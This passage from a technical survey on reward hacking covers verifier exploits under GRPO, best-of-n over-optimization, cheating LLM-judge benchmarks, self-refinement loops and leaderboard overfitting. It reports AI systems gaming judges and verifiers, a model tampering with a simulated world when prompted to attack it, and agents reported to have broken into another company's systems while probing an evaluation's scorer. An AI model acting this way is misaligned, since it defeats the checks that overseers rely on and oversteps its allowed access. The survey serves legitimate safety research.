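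| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Exploitation started somewhat earlier than the formula predicted but within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded.

In the run with Qwen2.5-7B shown above, the judge accepted the symbol less often than the opening phrase, which later replaced it. The same happened in several other runs. Once an exploit fills most of a group, the average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. A yes-or-no reward therefore still ranks exploits by how often the judge accepts them, much as random verdicts from a judge average out to a graded score. But it can't guide the policy in this way toward an exploit that the policy no longer produces.

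Blocking exploits one at a time helped little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had taken hold earlier, and another pattern took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. In three of four such runs with different patterns blocked, exposure correctly predicted the first exploit.

### Exploits too rare to find by chance

The three control runs with no added exploits showed no exploitation. Another run without added exploits used the verifier that policies had exploited most reliably in Huang and colleagues' work, and only 5 of 76,800 responses matched any of the patterns. At such low rates, the policy would get too few rewards to learn from in 300 steps, even if the judge accepted every matching response.

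These results suggest one way a graded reward could be more dangerous. It might lead the policy to rarer exploits by rewarding outputs that come close to them, whereas a yes-or-no reward can reinforce only exploits that the policy already produces. Lyu and colleagues did not test this inference, because they did not train on graded rewards.

Suppose an exploit needs two features, each of which appears independently in 2% of responses. Both appear together in 0.04% of responses, or about once every ten steps at 256 responses per step. Under a yes-or-no reward that accepts only the full exploit, the policy would need nearly 3,000 steps to collect 300 rewards. If a graded judge slightly overrates responses with only one of the features, about ten responses per step receive extra credit. Once training has raised each feature's frequency to 20%, the full exploit appears about ten times per step,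 and the policy can learn it quickly.

The example assumes that the judge overrates each feature separately and doesn't give more credit to partly correct solutions. Giving them more credit could lead the policy away from the exploit.

The lack of exploitation in the control runs shouldn't reassure developers too much. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run was an ordinary training run in which the policy settled on answering with opening phrases. Many models begin their solutions with such phrases, so a policy may only have to stop early to produce the exploit. Larger policies may also find patterns beyond the 14 that Lyu and colleagues' detectors recognize.

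### Why hard problems matter

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the original model had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, it occurred in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones.

The advantage in GRPO helps explain the difference. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

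$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges that policies later exploited accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. At those rates, GRPO gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received roughly 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be about 0.79 and 0.36, still more than twice as large on hard problems.

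A pattern also has to pass more often than the average response for training to make it more common. Suppose the judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time. On hard problems, this is well above the average of 21%, so training makes the exploit more common. On easy problems, it is slightly below the average of 64%, so training makes the exploit slightly less common. For example, in one run with a blocked pattern, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure among those predicted to spread passed 30% of the time, barely above the average of 26%, and it did not spread.

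Lyu and colleagues combine the two effects in a score that also uses $q_0$, the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's responses:

$$\frac{\hat p\,(f - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}.$$

It separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, mainly because it gave low scores to patterns that were common on easy problems but did not spread there. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between them. Even so, a developer who moves training to harder problems to give the model more to learn may also make exploitation more likely.

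### How the training algorithm changes the reward

The size of the advantage depends on both the algorithm and the problem. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with RLOO and DAPO on models that answer questions about images. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is the training recipe described earlier that discards tied groups, although Yao and colleagues mention only its loss function and its limit on update size in their settings.

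The experiment used a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal, 1 point for similar refusals and −1 for anything else, with a penalty for length. A much larger model then judged whether each response was reward hacking. Across models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it classified 48% to 53% of responses as reward hacking with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the share was 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 48.5% for the 4-billion and 45.5% for the 8-billion. GRPO was therefore the most resistant overall, but not at every size.

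Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resisted better because normalizing rewards within the group weakens extreme ones. If one response in a group of eight earns 5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO but only 2.47 under GRPO. With a yes-or-no reward of 1 or 0, GRPO gives the larger advantage, because a single accepted response still gets 2.47 under GRPO but only 1 under RLOO. If their explanation is right, GRPO's benefit in this experiment may not carry over to verifiers that answer yes or no.

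In the smallest model, GRPO also raised the reward more slowly than the other two. Some of its resistance may therefore be due to slower progress toward the exploit over the same amount of training.

### When wrong answers crowd out correct ones

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which rewards come from automated checks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, they analyze what happens when a policy produces both correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so that they can isolate the effect of accepting wrong ones.

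Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. The policy's true success rate is then $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, success falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the loss from wrong answers making up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the gain from more responses being accepted. Training always raises $p$ in this idealized model, so the verifier's reward rises whichever side is larger.

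Whether $q$ rises depends on how the policy's parameters link different responses. Let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make accepted wrong answers, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that the wrong share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)^\top (s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted wrong answers over correct ones. This could happen if learning to produce a correctly formatted answer also made copying a wrong one easier. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with $q$, so training reinforces wrong answers more strongly when they are more common among the accepted ones.

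In simulations with a small policy choosing among fixed responses, the results depended heavily on the initial value of $q$. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, success rose throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace six digits according to a rule and write the resulting 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and other digits wrong, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, so the exploit was already common when reinforcement learning began. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, using only 320 responses in total, and repeated this five times.

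| | Accepted by verifier | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |

As the verifier's acceptance rate approached 100%, the model almost completely stopped solving the task. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy would keep accepted responses in their original proportions, as discussed earlier for yes-or-no factuality rewards. Here, accepted answers went from about 1.3 wrong ones for every correct one to about 44. Moya and colleagues used no KL penalty, and copied hints were already more common than correct solutions early in training. Each accepted response earned the same reward, but training reinforced copied hints more often because the policy produced them more often.

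The experiment used one small model and an exploit built into every prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such exploits arise in practice. It shows how completely an exploit can displace correct answers when the verifier gives no partial credit.

### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, detect the problem from the prompts, responses, verdicts and model parameters in their training records alone. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B to the same question. Training produces the same record whether only A is correct, only B is correct, or both are, because the verifier's verdicts are the same in each case.

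A method that relies only on this record therefore cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones, because making B rarer helps in one case and does harm in the other. This limit applies to methods such as Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, a similar penalty failed to stop the exploit from spreading.

The proof does not apply to someone who knows something about the answers besides the verifier's verdicts. For example, anyone can see that a lone punctuation mark doesn't solve a mathematics problem, even if the verifier accepts it. Graded scores could also help if the developer knew how they related to correctness. Otherwise, finer scores from the same judge would leave the developer just as unsure which high-scoring answers were right.

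Moya and colleagues therefore added audits, in which a more trusted check labels some accepted answers as correct or wrong. The training program uses these labels to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted wrong answers more common. It removes the part of this estimate that would also change the acceptance rate, then moves the parameters in the direction opposite to what remains. If this step makes accepted wrong answers rarer without affecting the acceptance rate, it must make accepted correct answers more common.

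Starting from the same model, GRPO alone lowered correctness to 2.2%, while auditing every accepted answer raised it to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2% and used an average of 72 labels per run. A simpler version without the adjustment for acceptance improved more slowly but did about as well by the end. In these runs, the audit labels were always right, and every accepted answer had the same chance of being audited. Mistaken labels, or audits that systematically missed one kind of exploit, would weaken the correction.

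## Selecting outputs without any reward gradient

In the mathematics experiments, policies took up an exploit only if they already produced it often enough for training to reinforce it. If a developer instead leaves the policy unchanged, generates many outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, an exploit needs to appear only once. This process doesn't use derivatives, so it can't lead the policy to an exploit by following a reward gradient.

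### How many draws an exploit needs

In best-of-n, the program draws $n$ outputs independently. If an exploit makes up a share $p$ of the policy's outputs, the chance that all $n$ draws miss it is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of drawing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For an exploit that appears once in a thousand outputs, this is 1% with 10 draws, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

Whether the program then returns the exploit depends on what else it drew. If a graded judge rates the exploit above everything else, the program returns it whenever it appears. A yes-or-no judge gives every accepted output the same score, so the program has to choose among them at random. Suppose a share $c$ of outputs is correct and the judge accepts those and the exploit, but nothing else. The chance of returning the exploit is then

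$$\frac{p}{p+c}\,\big[1-(1-p-c)^n\big].$$

The table gives the chance of returning an exploit with $p = 0.001$.

| Outputs drawn | Graded judge that rates the exploit highest | Yes-or-no judge, 20% of outputs correct | Yes-or-no judge, 0.1% of outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.5% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.5% | 50.0% |

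On a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time, the yes-or-no judge almost never returns the exploit, however many outputs the program draws. This supports the view that graded scores are more dangerous. But the danger comes from ranking accepted outputs, while the argument about smooth feedback is about ranking failures. The yes-or-no judge also loses most of its advantage on hard problems. When correct answers are as rare as the exploit, it returns the exploit up to half the time, and when the policy never solves the problem, both judges return the exploit whenever it is drawn.

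A graded judge can also be the safer of the two. If it rates correct answers even slightly above the exploit, the program returns the exploit only when it has drawn no correct answer.

### Ranks and distance

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or shrinking all the gaps between them to almost nothing doesn't change which output is selected. A reward model with compressed scores, which slowed training in Razin and colleagues' experiments, would therefore work just as well for selection as the original. As in GRPO, a tiny gap that reflects only noise can have as much effect as a real difference.

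Let $u$ be an output's percentile among the policy's outputs, ranked by the judge's score and written as a number from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ draws falls below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$. Without selection the density is 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

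because the average of $\ln u$ for the winner is $-1/n$. At $n$ = 1,000, this is 5.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Drawing 60 times as many outputs adds only about 4 more.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when the policy rarely produces the same output twice, but it can be far too high otherwise. In the paper's example, a policy produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a reward of 1 for producing 1. Drawing more outputs can at most make the selected output always 1, so the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

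The same reasoning covers any yes-or-no judge. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of outputs, selection can at most discard the rejected ones, which makes each accepted output $1/a$ times as common and gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/a)$. At the 20.1% acceptance rate in the table's third column, accepted outputs become at most about 5 times as common, and the KL divergence is at most about 1.6 nats. A graded judge sets no such limit, because the program can keep narrowing its outputs to an ever smaller top-rated group.

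Selection can also affect later versions of a model. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs, as Beirami and colleagues note. If a selected output contains an exploit, a model fine-tuned this way can learn the exploit by imitation, with no reward at that stage.

### The first measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization under both selection and reinforcement learning. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used the labels to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others.

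The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d).$$

The coefficients depend on the reward model. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. On the second, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to $n$ = 60,000.

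Best-of-n reached both its gains and over-optimization at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how hard two methods optimize, because training can change a policy in many ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score. When they plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. As with AlignProp and DDPO in image generation, how far the judge's score had risen mattered more than which method raised it.

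Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimization. A larger policy gained less from selection and training but did not exploit the reward model noticeably more. These are old models. The gold measure was also a reward model of the same type as those it was checking, so the experiments would not reveal any blind spot they all shared.

### Why more draws can make the result worse

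The optimizer's curse that Turner described, the tendency to pick overrated options, applies to best-of-n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But an overrated winner can still be better than an average output. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. Then each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average, so drawing more outputs always improves the average quality of the winner. Drawing more can make the result worse on average only if the judge's errors follow some other pattern.

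Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which patterns do this. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at score percentile $u$. The average true reward under best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight moves toward the top percentiles. At $n$ = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Average quality can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and it eventually approaches the value of $Q$ at the very top.

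With independent normal errors, $Q$ rises to the best possible reward. If the probability of large errors falls only exponentially, as in the Laplace distribution, $Q$ levels off above the average reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and $Q$ falls back to its value for an output picked at random.

Choosing the highest-scoring output can be worse than choosing at random when the judge's scores vary more for bad outputs. For example, suppose half of all outputs are good, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with scores that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. The judge ranks a good output above a bad one 67% of the time, but 94% of outputs that score above 4 are bad. In similar simulations by Gui and colleagues, one judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-n selection with that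 judge still gave poor results.

The formula for $V(n)$ also explains why a yes-or-no judge is hard to over-optimize by drawing more outputs. For any one prompt, $Q$ has only two levels, one for rejected outputs and one for accepted outputs, so more draws can only raise expected quality if the accepted outputs are better on average, and can only lower it if they are worse. Averaged over many prompts, quality could still rise and then fall if, on some prompts, the judge accepts only a few outputs and those are worse than the ones it rejects.

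Khalaf and colleagues state that the true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ increases, whatever the true reward looks like. This seems too strong. Suppose outputs are correct 20% of the time in the bottom 30% of scores, 70% in the next 60%, 40% in the next 9.9%, and 70% in the top 0.1%. The formula for $V(n)$ then gives 52% correct with one draw, 61% with three, 42% with 50 and 59% with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker statement that allows this: $V$ can't have more turns than $Q$. A developer who stops at the first decline chooses the best $n$ only if $Q$ has a single peak.

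### How often selection fails on real outputs

Gui and colleagues looked for these failures in a public collection with 32 responses of known correctness to each prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested 13 reward models on all five subjects, which gave 65 combinations. In six of these, all in programming, the top eighth of responses by score was correct less often than the average response.

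Four of the six judges showed clear losses. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at $n$ = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by $n$ = 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, selection lowered the share from the start, and the losses at $n$ = 32 were 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points, respectively. Nemotron-340B showed this loss even though it is by far the largest of the four.

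The other 59 combinations are reassuring only for small searches. If two judges agree on everything except the top share $\delta$ of outputs, their best-of-n results can differ by at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^n$$

times the range of the true reward, which is the same expression as the chance of drawing a rare exploit. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores could therefore change the result by at most about 3 points at $n$ = 32, but by 63 points at $n$ = 1,000.

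A separate test used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the Tulu reward model received both the problem and the answer, accuracy did not clearly decline as the number of candidate answers, $n$, increased. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at $n$ = 4 and fell by 6 points by $n$ = 256. The missing problem was probably not the whole cause, because when the researchers kept the usual conversation format and hid only the problem's content, the decline was small and could have been noise. A developer can therefore create a weakness in the reward model by formatting its input in an unfamiliar way.

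### Holding selection back

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how few to draw. It assumes that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the policy's outputs, is $\varepsilon^2$. A low average leaves room for large errors on rare outputs. If all the error falls on $1/n$ of the outputs, each of these can be wrong by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ without changing the average. For example, with rewards from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one output in a thousand could be overrated by 0.32.

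Best-of-n is likely to find outputs this rare, so their bound on its shortfall from a good policy has two parts. One shrinks roughly as $1/n$, as the program becomes more likely to draw a good output, and the other grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. They also construct cases in which the loss grows this way. A developer who doesn't know the errors can't calculate the best $n$, which can differ from one prompt to the next.

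Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits how much selection can favor any single output. It chooses output $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\hat r$ the judge's score, $\beta$ a setting, and $\lambda$ a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs below the cutoff have no chance, and above it the preference grows in proportion to the score. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, no output can become more than about 20 times as common as before. An exploit that makes up 0.1% of outputs could therefore reach about 2%, compared with 63% under best-of-1,000. Drawing more outputs makes the method follow this formula more closely but doesn't raise the limit. In their grade-school mathematics experiments, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ increased,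 while accuracy under the new method held up.

One method that Khalaf and colleagues study, soft best-of-n, draws $n$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\lambda$ now controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. With two outputs scored 0.9 and 0.8 and $\lambda = 10$, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Their program HedgeTune finds the best $\lambda$ or the best $n$. In a simulation where the judge ranked its top 5% of outputs in reverse order of true reward, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50.

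HedgeTune and the remedy that Gui and colleagues tested both need a sample of outputs with known true rewards. Gui and colleagues used half of the responses' correctness labels to decide whether to cap $n$, and at what value, then measured the effect on the other half. Across all 65 combinations, the caps raised accuracy by only 0.85 percentage points over always drawing 32 responses, because most combinations needed no cap. In the six bad combinations, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points, and a version of soft best-of-n did about equally well. A simple measure of how often the judge ranks pairs correctly was almost as good at predicting where a cap would help.

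### One response that beats most answers

A searcher can also keep changing a single output and watch how the judge responds. Zheng, Pang and colleagues did this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), using benchmarks on which a language model judges other models' answers. They submitted the same uninformative response to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, this response had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time, a version of GPT-4o. It also scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

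Zheng and colleagues assumed that a cheater couldn't see the benchmark's instructions, so they ran their search on other instructions and relied on the response to carry over. The search was random and didn't use the judge's derivatives. A person had designed most of the exploit, which by itself achieved a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval. The search added about 10 points.

As in training, graded scores could guide this kind of search to an exploit whose parts rarely appear together, by rewarding each part separately. But a judge that gives only win-or-loss verdicts can provide similar guidance. If a searcher tests one response on hundreds of instructions, the response's share of wins can take hundreds of values, so the searcher can use it as a graded score. Repeated submissions to a leaderboard can similarly reveal something about its hidden test set.

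The judge in that test is now outdated, and the second version of Arena-Hard uses newer judges, so the 2024 response may no longer win. But the newer version has the same general weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy, which learned to refuse ordinary requests and praise its refusals, did very well on it.

### Agents that revise their own work

Language models can also improve an output by reading comments on it and trying again. The weights stay fixed, and what the model learns from the feedback exists only in its context, the text it takes as input. Comments can carry much more information than a score because they can name a fault and propose a correction.

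*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a loop leads to exploitation. One copy of a language model, the writer, revised essays, and a second copy, the evaluator, commented on each version and rated it. The ratings rose over successive revisions, while quality as people judged it stayed flat or fell. The writer had no instructions to deceive the evaluator. Because both were copies of the same model, they probably shared a standard for what makes an essay look good. The severity of the problem depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and evaluator shared. The study shows that graded scores and comments can lead to exploitation without training, but it doesn't separate the effect of the scores from that of the comments.

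Two studies from 2026 compare sparse and detailed feedback directly. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs that control ten players in a simulated world. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some players give up time to clean a river. After each version, the model saw either the program's average reward alone or that reward plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both cases, the model was told to maximize reward and revised its program three times.

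In Cleanup, the fuller feedback raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 1.14 to 1.37. In a simpler apple-gathering game, it made almost no difference. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can mean either too few cleaners or too many, which need opposite corrections. Low sustainability suggests too few, while low equality suggests too many, because cleaners earn less reward. The efficiency figure can't have helped, because it is the average reward multiplied by a constant. Each result comes from three runs, and the ranges for the two kinds of feedback overlap.

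Unlike a dense reward, this "dense" feedback uses the added numbers to explain the result without changing what the model should maximize, so the model gains nothing by inflating them. A developer may therefore be able to give a system more information to learn from without giving it more ways to earn reward.

In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to play games from a Tsinghua University student competition against archived programs by human contestants. Yang and colleagues gave the GLM-5.3 model either detailed replays of its practice matches or only a record of whether it had won. The table shows the rating and rank of its best program in each game.

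| Game | Detailed replays | Win or no win |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2236 (rank 1) | 1710 (rank 11) |
| AntWar | 1119 (rank 9) | 881 (rank 22) |
| Miracle | 1528 (rank 15) | 1461 (rank 23) |

The model scored higher with replays in all three games, but chance could explain much of this. Two of the study's other comparisons tested the same model on Pacman with replays, the same way of choosing opponents and the same number of opponents per request. It scored 2097 in one and 2704 in the other, a larger gap than the one in the table. In the main results, the model scored 1437 on Miracle with replays, below the 1461 it scored here without them. The agents in both columns also received a rating, a rank and results against each opponent up to 16 times, so neither group worked only from verdicts.

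The scores involve selection because Yang and colleagues report each run's highest rating. They note that the agents used feedback from the same opponents during development, so the ratings don't measure how well the programs would do against new opponents. They did not examine whether replays encouraged agents to exploit weaknesses specific to the original opponents.

Neither study therefore shows whether richer feedback increases exploitation. Gallego found no sign of it in the main runs with either kind of feedback, but was not trying to compare the two. In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the setup, and it found five ways to tamper with the simulated world. The tampering raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures, so a developer who relied on those measures to catch cheating would have missed it.

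An agent with tools may not need informative scores to find a blind spot, because it can study the scorer directly. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It said the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

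## Leaderboards and image classifiers that report less

A searcher who can't inspect a scorer has to learn about it from what it reports. Researchers in two older fields, machine learning competitions and image classification, measured how much reporting less protects the scorer.

### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

In a typical competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, the host publishes test questions, such as photographs to sort into two classes, and keeps the answers secret. Teams submit lists of answers as often as the rules allow. A public leaderboard shows each list's score on some of the questions, and the host uses the rest for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team could climb the public leaderboard without looking at the questions.

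1. The team submits $k$ lists of coin flips.
2. It keeps the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, it submits the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

If the leaderboard uses $n$ questions, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 4,000 questions that is 0.8 percentage points. The lists that score above 50% do so by 0.63 points on average, so each of them has a 50.63% chance of being right on any one leaderboard question. The majority vote adds up this small advantage over about $k/2$ lists, and the false gain is roughly

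$$\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \approx 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as it stays small. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 questions, it is about 11 points. The table gives expected scores on a leaderboard with 4,000 questions.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
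| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The second step uses only whether each list scored above 50%. A leaderboard that reported only that would therefore allow the same false gain as one that showed exact scores. Rounding every score to the nearest ten points would leave eleven possible scores but would stop this team, because nearly every random list would show 50%. Rounding would also hide most real improvements. How much a report reveals therefore depends on where the cutoffs between its levels fall, as well as on how many levels it has.

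### A leaderboard that reports only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, shows a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Let $e_t$ be the error rate of submission $t$ on the leaderboard questions, $R_t$ the error rate that the leaderboard then displays, and $\eta$ the margin. Then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} e_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } e_t < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

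Suppose the margin is one point and the leaderboard shows an error rate of 20%. If the team's next four submissions have error rates of 19.6%, 19.2%, 18.7% and 18.9%, the leaderboard shows 20%, 20%, 19% and 19%. The team can't tell that its second submission beat its first, or that its fourth was worse than its third.

Each new display lowers the error rate by at least $\eta$, so a team can see only about $1/\eta$ of them, however often it submits. This limits how much it can learn about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that after $k$ submissions, the displayed error rate is very likely to be within a constant multiple of

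$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the lowest true error rate among the submissions, if the host sets the margin suitably. The true error rate is the one that a submission would have on new questions from the same source.

The proof assumes that the host drew the questions independently from one source and that the loss on each question is bounded. It doesn't restrict how many submissions a team makes or how the team uses the results. However, keeping a separate score for each team works only if each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

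The guarantee covers the worst case and is loose. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's full formula allows an error of about 22 points at 95% confidence, even with the best margin. A million submissions raise this only to about 26 points. On an ordinary leaderboard, a million random lists would bring the majority vote close to 100%. In their experiment with 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin kept the false gain to about what the best single random list would gain by luck.

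Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even when the team fixes all its submissions in advance. The Ladder stops a team from combining what it learned from many scores, but the best of many noisy scores still overstates quality, as it does in best-of-n sampling.

Ordinary competitors seem to need less restraint than the coin-flipping team. Blum and Hardt recomputed a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams and found only small, statistically insignificant changes among the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in the first place. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little evidence of severe overfitting. Image classifiers are less accurate on fresh versions of well-known tests, by 3 to 15% on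 one and 11 to 14% on another, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to years of reuse.

Blum and Hardt suggest as an explanation that a team is in effect following the Ladder's rule on its own if it checks only whether its latest model clearly beats its previous best.

### Private tests of whole models

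On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several private versions of a model there and published only the score they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

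This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of single outputs, so the published score tends to be too high even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

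Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can keep the highest of several scores benefits from noise. The intervals were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then beat their average by about 20 points. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the versions also differed in quality, which makes the gain larger. Their two accounts of its size are inconsistent, since one gives about 100 points for 10 versions and the other gives about 50 points for 20. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because choosing the better model is a legitimate use of a test.

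Arena also replied that any company may submit as many private versions as capacity allows. A September 2025 policy from the organization, then called LMArena, restricts the leaderboard to generally available models. A company could still test several versions and release the one that scored highest.

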